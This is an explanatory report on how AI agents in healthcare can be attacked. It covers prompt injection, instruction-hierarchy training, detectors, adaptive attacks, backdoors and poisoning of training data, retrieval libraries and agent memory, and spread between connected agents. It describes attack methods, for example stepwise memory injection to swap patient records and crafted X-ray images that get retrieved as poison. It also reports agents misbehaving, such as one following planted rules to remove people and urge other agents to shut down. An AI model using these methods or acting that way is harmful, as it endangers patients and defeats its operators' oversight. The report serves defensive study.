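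The salesman, however, falsely claimed that a doctor had already reviewed the case, and the ranking offers no way to check this. If the model believes him, the order no longer breaks the practice's rule, so there is no conflict to resolve. His request to use a particular pharmacy causes a similar problem. Read literally, the definition lets a model follow a low-ranking instruction that contradicts nothing above it, and the practice may never have written a rule about pharmacies. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research in which claims of authority or expertise overrode the ranking in deployed models. Any letter from a specialist includes such a claim, and it is usually true.

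To train a model to follow the ranking, Guo and colleagues use many simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, where a short program can check whether the model obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. A second model without safety restrictions writes a conflicting message, tries it on the model in training and revises it based on the result. The model in training receives a reward for answers that pass the program's check. The attacks become harder to resist as the model improves, because the attacker works against the current version.

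This procedure raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so it still failed nearly 12% of the time. Some of its other scores fell modestly. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its score on a difficult science test did not change. The training tasks were not clinical, and the published results do not show whether the model would learn to distrust a fake consultant's letter without ignoring real ones.

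A hospital usually cannot do this training itself. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that the training requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a commercial model doesn't have. The customer can still mark outside text, but a model that hasn't been trained to follow the markings may ignore them.

### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that screens text before the main model reads it or checks the answer afterwards. A hospital can use one with a model it cannot retrain. Detectors differ in how they handle text they flag. In tests by Sakib and colleagues, PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel flagged the whole patient record, and the system then gave no answer for it, while PromptArmor tried to find and remove only the injected text.

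Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital group screens 20,000 documents a day and 2 of them are malicious. A detector that flags 99% of malicious documents and 1% of harmless ones would, on average, raise about 200 false alarms a day and about 2 correct ones.

- True alarms: 2 × 0.99 = 1.98, or about 2 a day.
- False alarms: 19,998 × 0.01 = 199.98, or about 200 a day.

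Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The same thing happens when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease. If each alarm takes three minutes to check, the hospital group's staff need ten hours a day to check them all, and people who find nothing 99 times out of 100 tend to stop looking carefully. If nobody checks, the agent misses all or part of about 200 legitimate documents a day. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for false alarms to be no more common than real ones. The detector would also miss about seven malicious documents a year.

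The false alarm rate in medicine may be higher than the 1% in this example. Clinical letters are full of real instructions, such as to stop a blood thinner before an operation, and software that searches for commands could easily mistake them for injections. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation also assumes that the 99% holds when the attacker knows about the detector. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested that assumption on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the best candidates. Algorithms produced some of the attacks, and more than 500 people in an online competition produced others. Against most of the defences, the attacks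 succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Two defences change the wording of the prompt, either by marking the text to be trusted or by repeating the user's request. About 1% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded against them, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search also got past three of four detectors in more than 90% of cases and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office procedure, for example by presenting the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. Nasr and colleagues note that a detector could not flag such text without raising many more false alarms. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

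These attackers had plenty of computing power, and the automated search received the detector's confidence score after every attempt. A salesman sending a fax would have neither advantage. But the human participants, who often had only limited feedback, collectively broke every scenario in a subset of the tests, while the automated search broke 69%.

Training may still work. Nasr and colleagues attribute its failures to the use of fixed collections of attacks, and note that in image recognition, only training against attacks generated during training has given real robustness. Guo and colleagues designed their procedure this way, and the two papers share authors. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), models trained on a few hand-written attacks may fail against new ones even in the same scenario, so Google trained Gemini on a much broader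 range of automatically generated attacks.

A later study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), tested nine sets of defences against an automated attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with their default settings leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. The only defence that worked was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That check suited the task because a program can search for a known secret. It couldn't catch every plausible but wrong dose in the same way, because nobody can list them all.

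### What the 2026 system cards report

Developers publish many of their own results in system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe its tests. Several use tests from Gray Swan, a security firm that also runs a public competition in prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

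Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. The rates also count every failed experiment along the way, which lowers them. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios, and even against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Agents that worked through tools, as most health AI agents do, were more vulnerable (4.8%) than those that wrote code (2.5%).

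System cards show how much an attack's success depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report figures for two earlier Anthropic models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison of newer ones.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
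|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan indirect injection | – | 16.5% within 15 |
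| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan indirect injection | – | 20.0% within 15 |

Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who makes many attempts can have a good chance of success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

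Real attempts are not independent. If they were, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give Claude Opus 4.5 a 99% failure rate within 100 attempts, well above the 63% that Gray Swan measured (the previous calculation also gave 63%, but this is a coincidence). Some scenarios are probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible. In an extreme case, an average rate of 1% could mean that 10% of attempts succeed in one scenario in ten and none succeed in the others. If someone then made 100 attempts at a random scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed is only about 10%. A hospital would need to know whether its own agent is more like the easy scenarios or the hard ones, and it cannot learn that from an average over somebody else's scenarios.

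Results also vary with what the agent operates. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly when it operated a screen. VentureBeat reports that in a coding test of the later Opus 4.8, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. The tests may have differed, so the newer model was not necessarily worse. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly in the chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. An agent that reads letters and charts mostly faces the second kind of attack.

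The best result so far is for web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. Attackers do not choose at random, so that limit may not hold in practice.

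### A structural flaw and falling rates

David C expects prompt injection to persist because a prompt has no separate slot for data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The competition offers some support for this view, since one template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a weakness in how models generally learn to follow instructions.

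Anthropic's figures do not contradict this, because a flaw can be permanent and still become rare. The fall in the success rate within 15 attempts, from 5.5% to 2.0%, is a real improvement if it carries over to other settings. It may not carry over completely. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their models, so newer models may do well on its tests partly because they have learned from similar examples. Progress is also uneven, since GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5 (20.0% against 20.8%). Dziemian and colleagues found no significant link between a model's general ability and its resistance.

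How much a low success rate protects a hospital depends on the attacker. Suppose an agent reads one malicious letter a week from senders who make no special effort. At 4.7% per letter, it would follow two or three a year, and at 0.2%, about one every ten years. But if the agent runs on a commercial model, a determined attacker can open his own account, test letters on the same model until one works, and send the hospital only that one. He would have to guess the hospital's instructions and tools, and the attack may well fail as a result. Still, when Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had beaten Claude and GPT models, at least half of them worked again.

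## How can training data, retrieved documents and memory be poisoned?

Attackers can poison a model's training data, the documents it retrieves or an agent's memory. Each target requires different access, and the hospital repairs the damage to each differently.

### False medical facts in training data

Developers train large language models on enormous collections of text, much of it copied from the public web by programs called crawlers. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts this text well. Anyone who can publish a web page may therefore contribute to a future model's training data without access to the developer's systems, although crawlers may miss the page or the developer's filters may remove it.

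Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team works, reports that the researchers added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a popular public training dataset. One example was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. They also showed that an attacker could hide a fake article from human visitors in a web page's code, where a crawler would still find it.

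The risk of medical harm rose significantly when misinformation made up as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one token in 100,000. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them increased by 4.8%. The increase is modest, but it would affect every hospital that used the poisoned model.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Goh and colleagues point out that common medical benchmarks such as MedQA use closed, exam-style questions, which mainly test recall. A model can pick the right option from a list and still write something dangerous in an open-ended answer. Benchmarks also average over many subjects, while an attacker may target a single drug. If 3 questions out of 1,000 concern that drug, poisoning those answers can lower the score by at most 0.3 percentage points, which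 looks like chance variation. Poisoned fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further on a smaller set of examples, can also leave benchmark scores almost unchanged. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, GPT-4o scored about the same on three medical benchmarks before and after researchers fine-tuned it on poisoned examples.

Goh and colleagues recommend newer benchmarks that make a model reason through a case in several steps, because they expect those steps to reveal manipulated logic. Such benchmarks may help against false facts, but they would not expose a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase, unless the test happened to include that phrase.

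Alber and colleagues instead proposed checking what the model writes. Their program compares the model's statements with a biomedical knowledge graph, which stores established facts as links between terms, such as a drug and a disease it treats. It flags statements that do not match. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines this figure with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%, so about one alarm in five must have been false. As with injection detectors, that share would rise in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. The check works with any model and runs on ordinary computers, but it covers only general medical knowledge, so it would not detect that an agent had deleted a penicillin allergy from a patient's record.

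### Why the number of documents matters

Alber and colleagues measured the poison as a share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that for backdoor attacks, the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so routine tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

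The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They gave each size about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, because larger models usually need more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. Each had a passage from an ordinary document, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also tried some other amounts of clean text and trained three models for each set-up, for a total of 72.

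The researchers measured the effect by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to raise perplexity by more than 200 for every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

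Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. If an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, larger training sets would be harder to poison. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had earlier poisoned 0.1% of their data. At the document length Souly and colleagues used, that share would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. One person could plausibly publish 250 web pages, but probably not 155,000. A larger training set also draws on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to plant poisoned documents.

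Souly and colleagues suggest that the pattern could arise because larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that the trigger never appears in clean text, so adding more clean text does not contradict the poison. False medical facts are different because the web contains many accurate statements about vaccines, and more of them might well weaken a lie. The figure of 250 documents may therefore not apply to the kind of misinformation that Alber and colleagues studied.

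The backdoor in the main experiment was also narrow and harmless. It made the model produce gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it during training. They leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as making an agent take a harmful action in a certain situation, would need more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived this training, but in models of up to 7 billion parameters and with a much larger share of the training data poisoned.

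In a smaller experiment from the same study, the researchers tested a more dangerous behaviour by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included the trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo had similar results. This may matter more to hospitals than the main experiment, because they are much more likely to fine-tune a model on their own notes than to train one from scratch.

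### Insiders and altered models

When a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own records, the staff who write those records are also writing training data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats insiders as the main threat for this reason. A radiology technician or a research coordinator can add records as part of the job, without any access to the model's code. The paper is a threat analysis that draws on 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 to construct eight hypothetical scenarios. The researchers did not poison any system themselves.

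Abtahi and colleagues describe eight scenarios. In one, an insider who can give feedback on a clinical model's answers rewards recommendations that favour a certain medication. In another, a group of fake patients visits clinics and recites scripted histories. An AI scribe records the visits, and the false histories enter the EHR, which developers later use to train other models. The researchers estimate that this second attack would cost between $50,000 and $200,000, and they know of no precedent for it. They rate their confidence in this scenario and two others as low, and in the remaining five as medium. A high rating would have required direct support from health-care studies.

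They also estimate that a hospital would often need 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, and sometimes years, partly because privacy laws limit comparisons between patients and between institutions. No documented attack confirms these delays. They open with a hypothetical example in which 250 poisoned images in a collection of a million make a radiology system miss early lung cancers. The example resembles the result for text-generating models, but it does not show that 250 images would work on an image classifier in a hospital.

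An attacker who can edit a model's weights can insert false facts without touching its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers inserted false biomedical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights. They checked the method on 1,025 facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Commercial vendors keep their weights on their own servers, but many hospitals run freely available models on their own computers so that patient data stays in the building. Goh and colleagues warn that somebody could alter such a model and upload the copy to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

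### Provenance checks and repair of a poisoned model

Goh and colleagues propose provenance checks to trace where a model and its data came from before the model enters clinical use. The developer or vendor would document the sources of the training data and how the data was filtered. If the model was fine-tuned on clinical notes, the developer or vendor would also record which systems the notes came from and what period they covered. The hospital's IT security team would verify these documents, confirm the model's origin and check that it had been tested for backdoors. A clinical committee would oversee tests of the model's medical performance. If a model failed, the team would investigate rather than just reject it, since a late failure might point to a sophisticated attack.

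These checks work best for small, well-defined collections. A hospital can list the clinics whose notes it used and confirm that the file it downloaded matches the one the original developer published, but it cannot inspect hundreds of billions of tokens from the web. Even a complete list of sources would not reveal a technician's false entries, because they would come from the right hospital and system.

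Poison in the training data can affect everybody who uses the model, for as long as the model stays in service. Deleting the poisoned documents afterwards doesn't undo the damage, because training has already changed the weights. Further training on clean data may help. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. It weakened slowly over at least 1,700 steps of further clean training, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The usual safety training is less dependable. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which backdoors survived all three main techniques.

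The surest way to repair a poisoned model is to retrain it on clean data or return to a version that predates the poison. A hospital that rents a model depends on its vendor for either. A hospital that runs its own can keep earlier versions, but it still has to work out which one was clean. Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing a radiology system's current answers with those of the two previous versions and asking radiologists to review disagreements. They label this proposal unvalidated, and it would also miss any poison already present in the oldest of the three versions.

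### False documents in a retrieval library

A document in a retrieval library can influence the agent's next answer without any retraining. To plant one, an attacker must be able to add or edit entries. The staff who maintain the library can do this, as can anyone who has their passwords or works for the company that supplies the reference material. If the agent searches the open web, any site owner can plant a document. False information can be enough to mislead the agent, even without instructions, as with the invented grant programme in Qiu and colleagues' experiment.

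Language models accept false information more readily when it looks professional. In a *Lancet Digital Health* study of 20 models, errors in realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* explains that the notes were real hospital summaries with one fabricated recommendation added. A hospital's library is mostly written in this professional style. But like Lee and colleagues, the researchers put the false text directly in the models' input and did not test whether an agent would retrieve it.

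*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) tested both steps. The systems tested used libraries of medical images with accompanying text, such as chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. When a user submits a new image, the system finds the most similar one in the library and gives that image's text to the model as a guide. To compare images, the system converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is nearly the same for similar pictures. Chest X-rays look much alike, so many images in the library are similar to a new X-ray, and an image planted at random would seldom be the most similar.

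The attackers in this experiment did not know what users would ask, but they had a sample of images like those in the library. They sorted the sample into 40 groups and calculated a typical embedding for each. For every group they chose a suitable image x₀ and searched for a slightly altered version x that solved this problem:

maximise cos(f(x), μ), while no pixel in x differs from x₀ by more than 16/255 of the brightness range

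Here f(x) is the embedding of the altered image and μ is the typical embedding of the group. The cosine measures their similarity and equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The altered image still looks normal to a person, but the system retrieves it for many different queries.

The researchers then had GPT-5 rewrite the reports to exploit real uncertainty, because a model with medical knowledge tends to correct or reject blatant errors. Some rewritten reports changed the severity of a finding, for example from acute to chronic. Others replaced the diagnosis with one that looks similar on an image and is about as common, or changed the advice from an immediate CT scan to a follow-up in six months.

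The 40 planted entries made up less than 1% of each library. Performance fell by an average of 8.78% across five models and several tasks, compared with a clean library. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5. The scores are corrected for lucky guesses, so 0% means no better than chance and 100% means no errors. Where the table gives two figures for the poisoned library, they come from two retrieval programs.

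| Task for GPT-5 | No library | Clean library | Poisoned library | Only queries that retrieved a planted entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, IU-XRay | 88% | 94% | 92%, 94% | 87% |
| Yes/no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 61% | 73% | 63%, 67% | 50% |
| Multiple choice, MIMIC-CXR | 75% | 81% | 70%, 72% | 44% |
| Tissue images, MHIST | 31% | 69% | 49%, 49% | 30% |

The average decline was small, but performance fell much more when the system retrieved a planted entry. On the multiple-choice questions about MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays, GPT-5 did worse with a poisoned library than with no library. The last column may exaggerate the effect, since the queries that retrieved planted entries could already have been harder than average. The main tests also gave the model only one retrieved case. A system that retrieves five might show the model four genuine reports alongside the false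 one.

Yang and colleagues tried three filters that inspect a library before use. Two removed images or texts that were unusually similar to one another or unusually different from the rest, and one removed entries whose image and text did not match. None had much effect on how often the system retrieved the planted entries, because those entries looked normal.

A provenance check tests where an entry came from, so it can catch a forgery that looks plausible. If the library accepts only reports from the hospital's own imaging archive and records who added each one, an outsider's forgery has no valid origin. An insider could still pass the check. On the open web, the best a hospital can do is restrict the agent to certain sites and trust their owners. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends provenance checks on retrieved content. It also describes planted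 instructions in such content as a more pressing risk for many agents than poisoned training data.

The false document can keep affecting the agent's answers until somebody removes it. To do so, the hospital has to delete it from both the library and the search index, or restore both from an earlier copy. This is much easier than retraining a model, but it does not correct the answers the agent has already given. If the system logged which documents it used for each answer, staff can find the affected patients. Without such a log, they might have to review every answer given while the document was in the library.

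### False memories about patients

After each task, many agents store the user's question and their own reasoning in memory. When a similar question arrives, the agent retrieves the stored cases and adds them to the model's input as worked examples. If all staff share one memory, any of them can influence the answers their colleagues receive.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an attacker can poison an agent's memory with only an ordinary user account. Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. He asks a routine question about A and adds that A's data is now stored under B's number, which is plausible because hospitals do merge duplicate records. The agent accepts this, looks up B, and stores the question with its own reasoning.

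A stored question containing an odd remark would not closely resemble a clinician's usual questions, so the agent might never retrieve it. The attacker therefore repeats the process, shortening the remark each time. The agent keeps switching from A to B because it retrieves its own earlier cases as examples. Eventually, the memory contains a normal question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the agent retrieves this case and may copy it. If she asked how long A had spent in intensive care, the reply might be just a number of days, with nothing to show that it belongs to someone else.

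Dong and colleagues tested the attack on EHRAgent, a research agent that answers questions about patients by writing and running database code. They used GPT-4 as its model and two collections of real hospital data, MIMIC-III and eICU. In each collection they chose nine pairs of patients or drugs. For each pair they sent 15 attack questions mixed with 50 ordinary ones from simulated users, then asked 30 test questions.

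In the MIMIC-III tests, the attacker tried to make EHRAgent mistake one patient for another. The agent stored false reasoning for 95.6% of the attacker's questions and confused the patients in 57% of the tests. In the eICU tests, the attacker tried to make the agent replace one medication with another and succeeded 90% of the time. The agent answered unrelated questions about as well as before, so staff would have had little reason to suspect an attack. EHRAgent stored every case because its users cannot easily tell whether an answer is correct.

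Legitimate entries weakened the attack on patients much more than the attack on medications. In a further test with three pairs from each collection, Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100. The success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for patients, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% for medications. They suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and differ little from one patient to the next, so the agent may retrieve a legitimate entry about another patient instead of the planted one.

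A January 2026 follow-up, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), examined this dilution more closely. The researchers attacked a similar agent that started with either an empty memory or six legitimate entries. Four entries were general medical questions, and two concerned the patient whose data the attacker wanted to misdirect. The researchers also varied how many stored cases the agent retrieved for each question.

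| Memory before the attack | Cases retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six legitimate questions about the patient were enough to reduce the attack's success rate from 62% to about 7%. They resembled the doctor's question more closely than the planted ones did, so the agent retrieved them first. When the agent retrieved more cases, it also retrieved planted ones, and the success rate rose again. Sending four planted questions instead of two gave the attacker little advantage.

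Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital because its systems contain far more records. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from one pair of patients and one question. The size of the hospital's database matters less than the number of legitimate entries about the same patient in the agent's memory. A newly admitted patient would have none, so an attacker who can choose a victim could pick such a patient. If the results of Dong and colleagues hold, legitimate entries would also probably do little to weaken an attack that aims to confuse two medications.

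### Screening and restoring an agent's memory

One defence is to inspect each question before the agent stores it, which Dong and colleagues tested using GPT-4o. When they told it to look for claims that one patient's data was stored under another patient, it caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III. With the same instruction, it caught none of the attack questions aimed at agents that did other kinds of work. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of the 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions, so the agent would have lost most of the harmless questions it could have learned from.

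Sunil and colleagues built a more elaborate screen that gives each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1, based on whether the code is safe and fits the question, whether the answer is correct and whether the text contains known patterns of poisoning. The agent stores only entries with high scores. An entry's score declines as it ages, and the agent ignores entries whose score has fallen too low.

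They ran it with two models and 101 attack questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the screen rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones. This kept poisoned entries out, but it left the memory empty and therefore useless to the agent. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the screen accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of the accepted entries were poisoned. All 82 had received a perfect score of 1, so the later filter could not separate the poisoned entries from the harmless ones. The screen had largely measured the model's confidence, which was also high for well-written false entries.

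A hospital might do even worse with the same design. One of the checks compares the agent's answer with the correct answer in the test data, which a hospital would not have for new questions. The screen also adds model calls to every task, and sometimes a second run of the agent's code. Sunil and colleagues suggest a narrower check that looks more practical. Before storing a claim that one patient's record has replaced another's, the agent would look it up in a trusted database. Hospitals already keep an index of patient identities that it could use. This check would stop false mergers of patient records, but not false claims about drugs.

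Giving each user a separate memory would prevent one clinician from poisoning another's, but the agent would lose the shared experience that makes memory useful. Dong and colleagues note that an attacker could still take over the victim's account.

A planted entry can keep influencing the agent until the system deletes it or retrieves more relevant entries instead. A hospital can repair the memory by rollback, which means restoring it from a copy made before the attack. The hospital then loses every legitimate entry added after that copy was made, and it has to know when the attack began to choose a clean copy. If it keeps copies for 30 days and discovers the attack after 60, every copy contains the planted entry.

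Deleting only the attacker's entries would preserve more, if the system records which user caused each one. But this may not be enough in an agent that stores every case. When the planted case misleads the agent about patient A, the agent saves its answer as a new case under the name of the doctor who asked. The false link to patient B then remains in entries that the attacker never wrote. To find them, the hospital would need a record of which stored cases the agent used for each answer, and it would have to delete every entry derived from the attacker's questions.

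## How does an attack spread between connected agents and systems?

A poisoned memory can mislead everyone who uses the same agent. If that agent also sends the false information to other agents or writes it in the chart, cleaning the agent's memory does not remove those copies. An attack can spread through such connections by four routes, some better supported by evidence than others.

| Route | What happens | Evidence |
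|---|---|---|
| Agent to agent | One agent's output becomes input that another agent trusts | Experiments with simulated medical teams, and a live test outside medicine |
| Borrowed permissions | Someone induces an agent to do what they may not do themselves | Tests on a medical report-writing application, and a live test outside medicine |
| Shared records | A false note enters a chart, and other organisations copy it | Inferred from how records move |
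| Shared suppliers | An attacker who controls a connector, model or library reaches its customers | Individual techniques studied in the laboratory; spread to many hospitals inferred |

### What a connection adds

Suppose the practice in the prescription example divides its work among three agents. One summarises incoming faxes, another reads charts and renews prescriptions, and a third sends messages to patients and pharmacies. The salesman now only has to fool the summarising agent. His claim that a doctor has reviewed the kidney results then reaches the renewal agent in a summary from inside the practice, without the letterhead and fax number that might have raised doubts.

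Dividing the work can also hide the risk of a data leak. None of the three agents meets all of Willison's conditions for data theft, but together they do, so a practice that tested each agent separately could miss the danger. *SafeFlow* (2026) cites research that found weaknesses of this kind, which tests of single agents do not reveal. It proposes marking text from untrusted sources, passing the mark to every agent that receives something derived from that text, and holding back consequential actions until the whole path has been checked.

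### One agent's output becomes another's input

An attacker first plants a claim or instruction in outside material that an agent reads. That agent repeats it in its output, and the next agent acts on it, stores it or passes it on. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) calls this prompt infection and warns that it can spread through a whole network when agents message each other without a central program in charge.

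Longer chains also give the attack more chances to fail. If the planted text has an independent 50% chance of surviving each of three handovers, it reaches the end in one case in eight (0.5³ = 0.125). An attacker can improve those odds by planting an instruction to copy the text.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested connected agents outside medicine. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had their own memory, e-mail accounts and access to a shared chat server. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and had almost no restrictions on what they could do.

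In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a set of house rules in an online document that the researcher could still edit. The agent stored a link to the document in its memory. The researcher later added harmful rules, and the agent followed them when reminded to check the document. It removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to a second agent without being asked, which could have let the researcher influence that agent too. The case study does not describe the second agent obeying the rules.

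Unlike planting a false memory, this attack never changed the entry in the agent's memory, so a hospital that inspected the memory would have found the same harmless link before and after the attack. A hospital's agent would have the same weakness if it relied on a policy page that an outside organisation maintains, because staff approval of the page would not cover later edits.

Other attacks failed. One agent refused to broadcast a disguised instruction meant to spread from reader to reader, even when the researcher hid it in an image. A second agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the agent it warned became more cautious, so connections can spread warnings too. The work, which Shapira and colleagues describe as exploratory, shows that these security failures can happen but not how often. A hospital should give its agents far less freedom than the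 tested agents had.

### Malicious agents in a medical team

Two medical experiments assumed that an attacker already controlled some of the agents. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave dangerous medical requests to teams of five GPT-4o agents. They then replaced one agent with a malicious one that invented citations, fabricated evidence and claimed that other professionals agreed. Another model scored the safety of the answers.

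The damage depended on how the agents communicated. When all five shared a pool of messages, the safety score for the opening of the answer fell by 8.7%. It fell by 6.0% in teams with a leader, 3.2% in teams that worked in layers, and 2.6% when agents exchanged messages directly with no leader. After three rounds of discussion, the drop in teams with a leader had grown to 17.2%.

Chen and colleagues' leaderless teams did well when discussing a single question, where four honest agents could dilute the influence of one dishonest agent. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the warning about networks without a central program. If each agent can file orders or send messages, one deceived agent can do harm before the others respond. The comparison between layouts is also imprecise because the scoring model judged the whole discussion in some layouts and only the final answer in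 others.

In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) had four assistant agents recommend the same wrong treatment to a "doctor" agent. The doctor agent gave a wrong prescription for 98% of 50 questions, whether or not it was told to respect the majority. However, the researchers counted any departure from the guideline as harmful, even a different dose, so the assistants may not have caused all these errors.

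A verifier agent compared each of the 50 prescriptions with clinical guidelines and corrected them all. This was an easy test because the correct answers also came from guidelines. With real patients, doctors often have a good reason to depart from a guideline, such as an allergy or a second disease.

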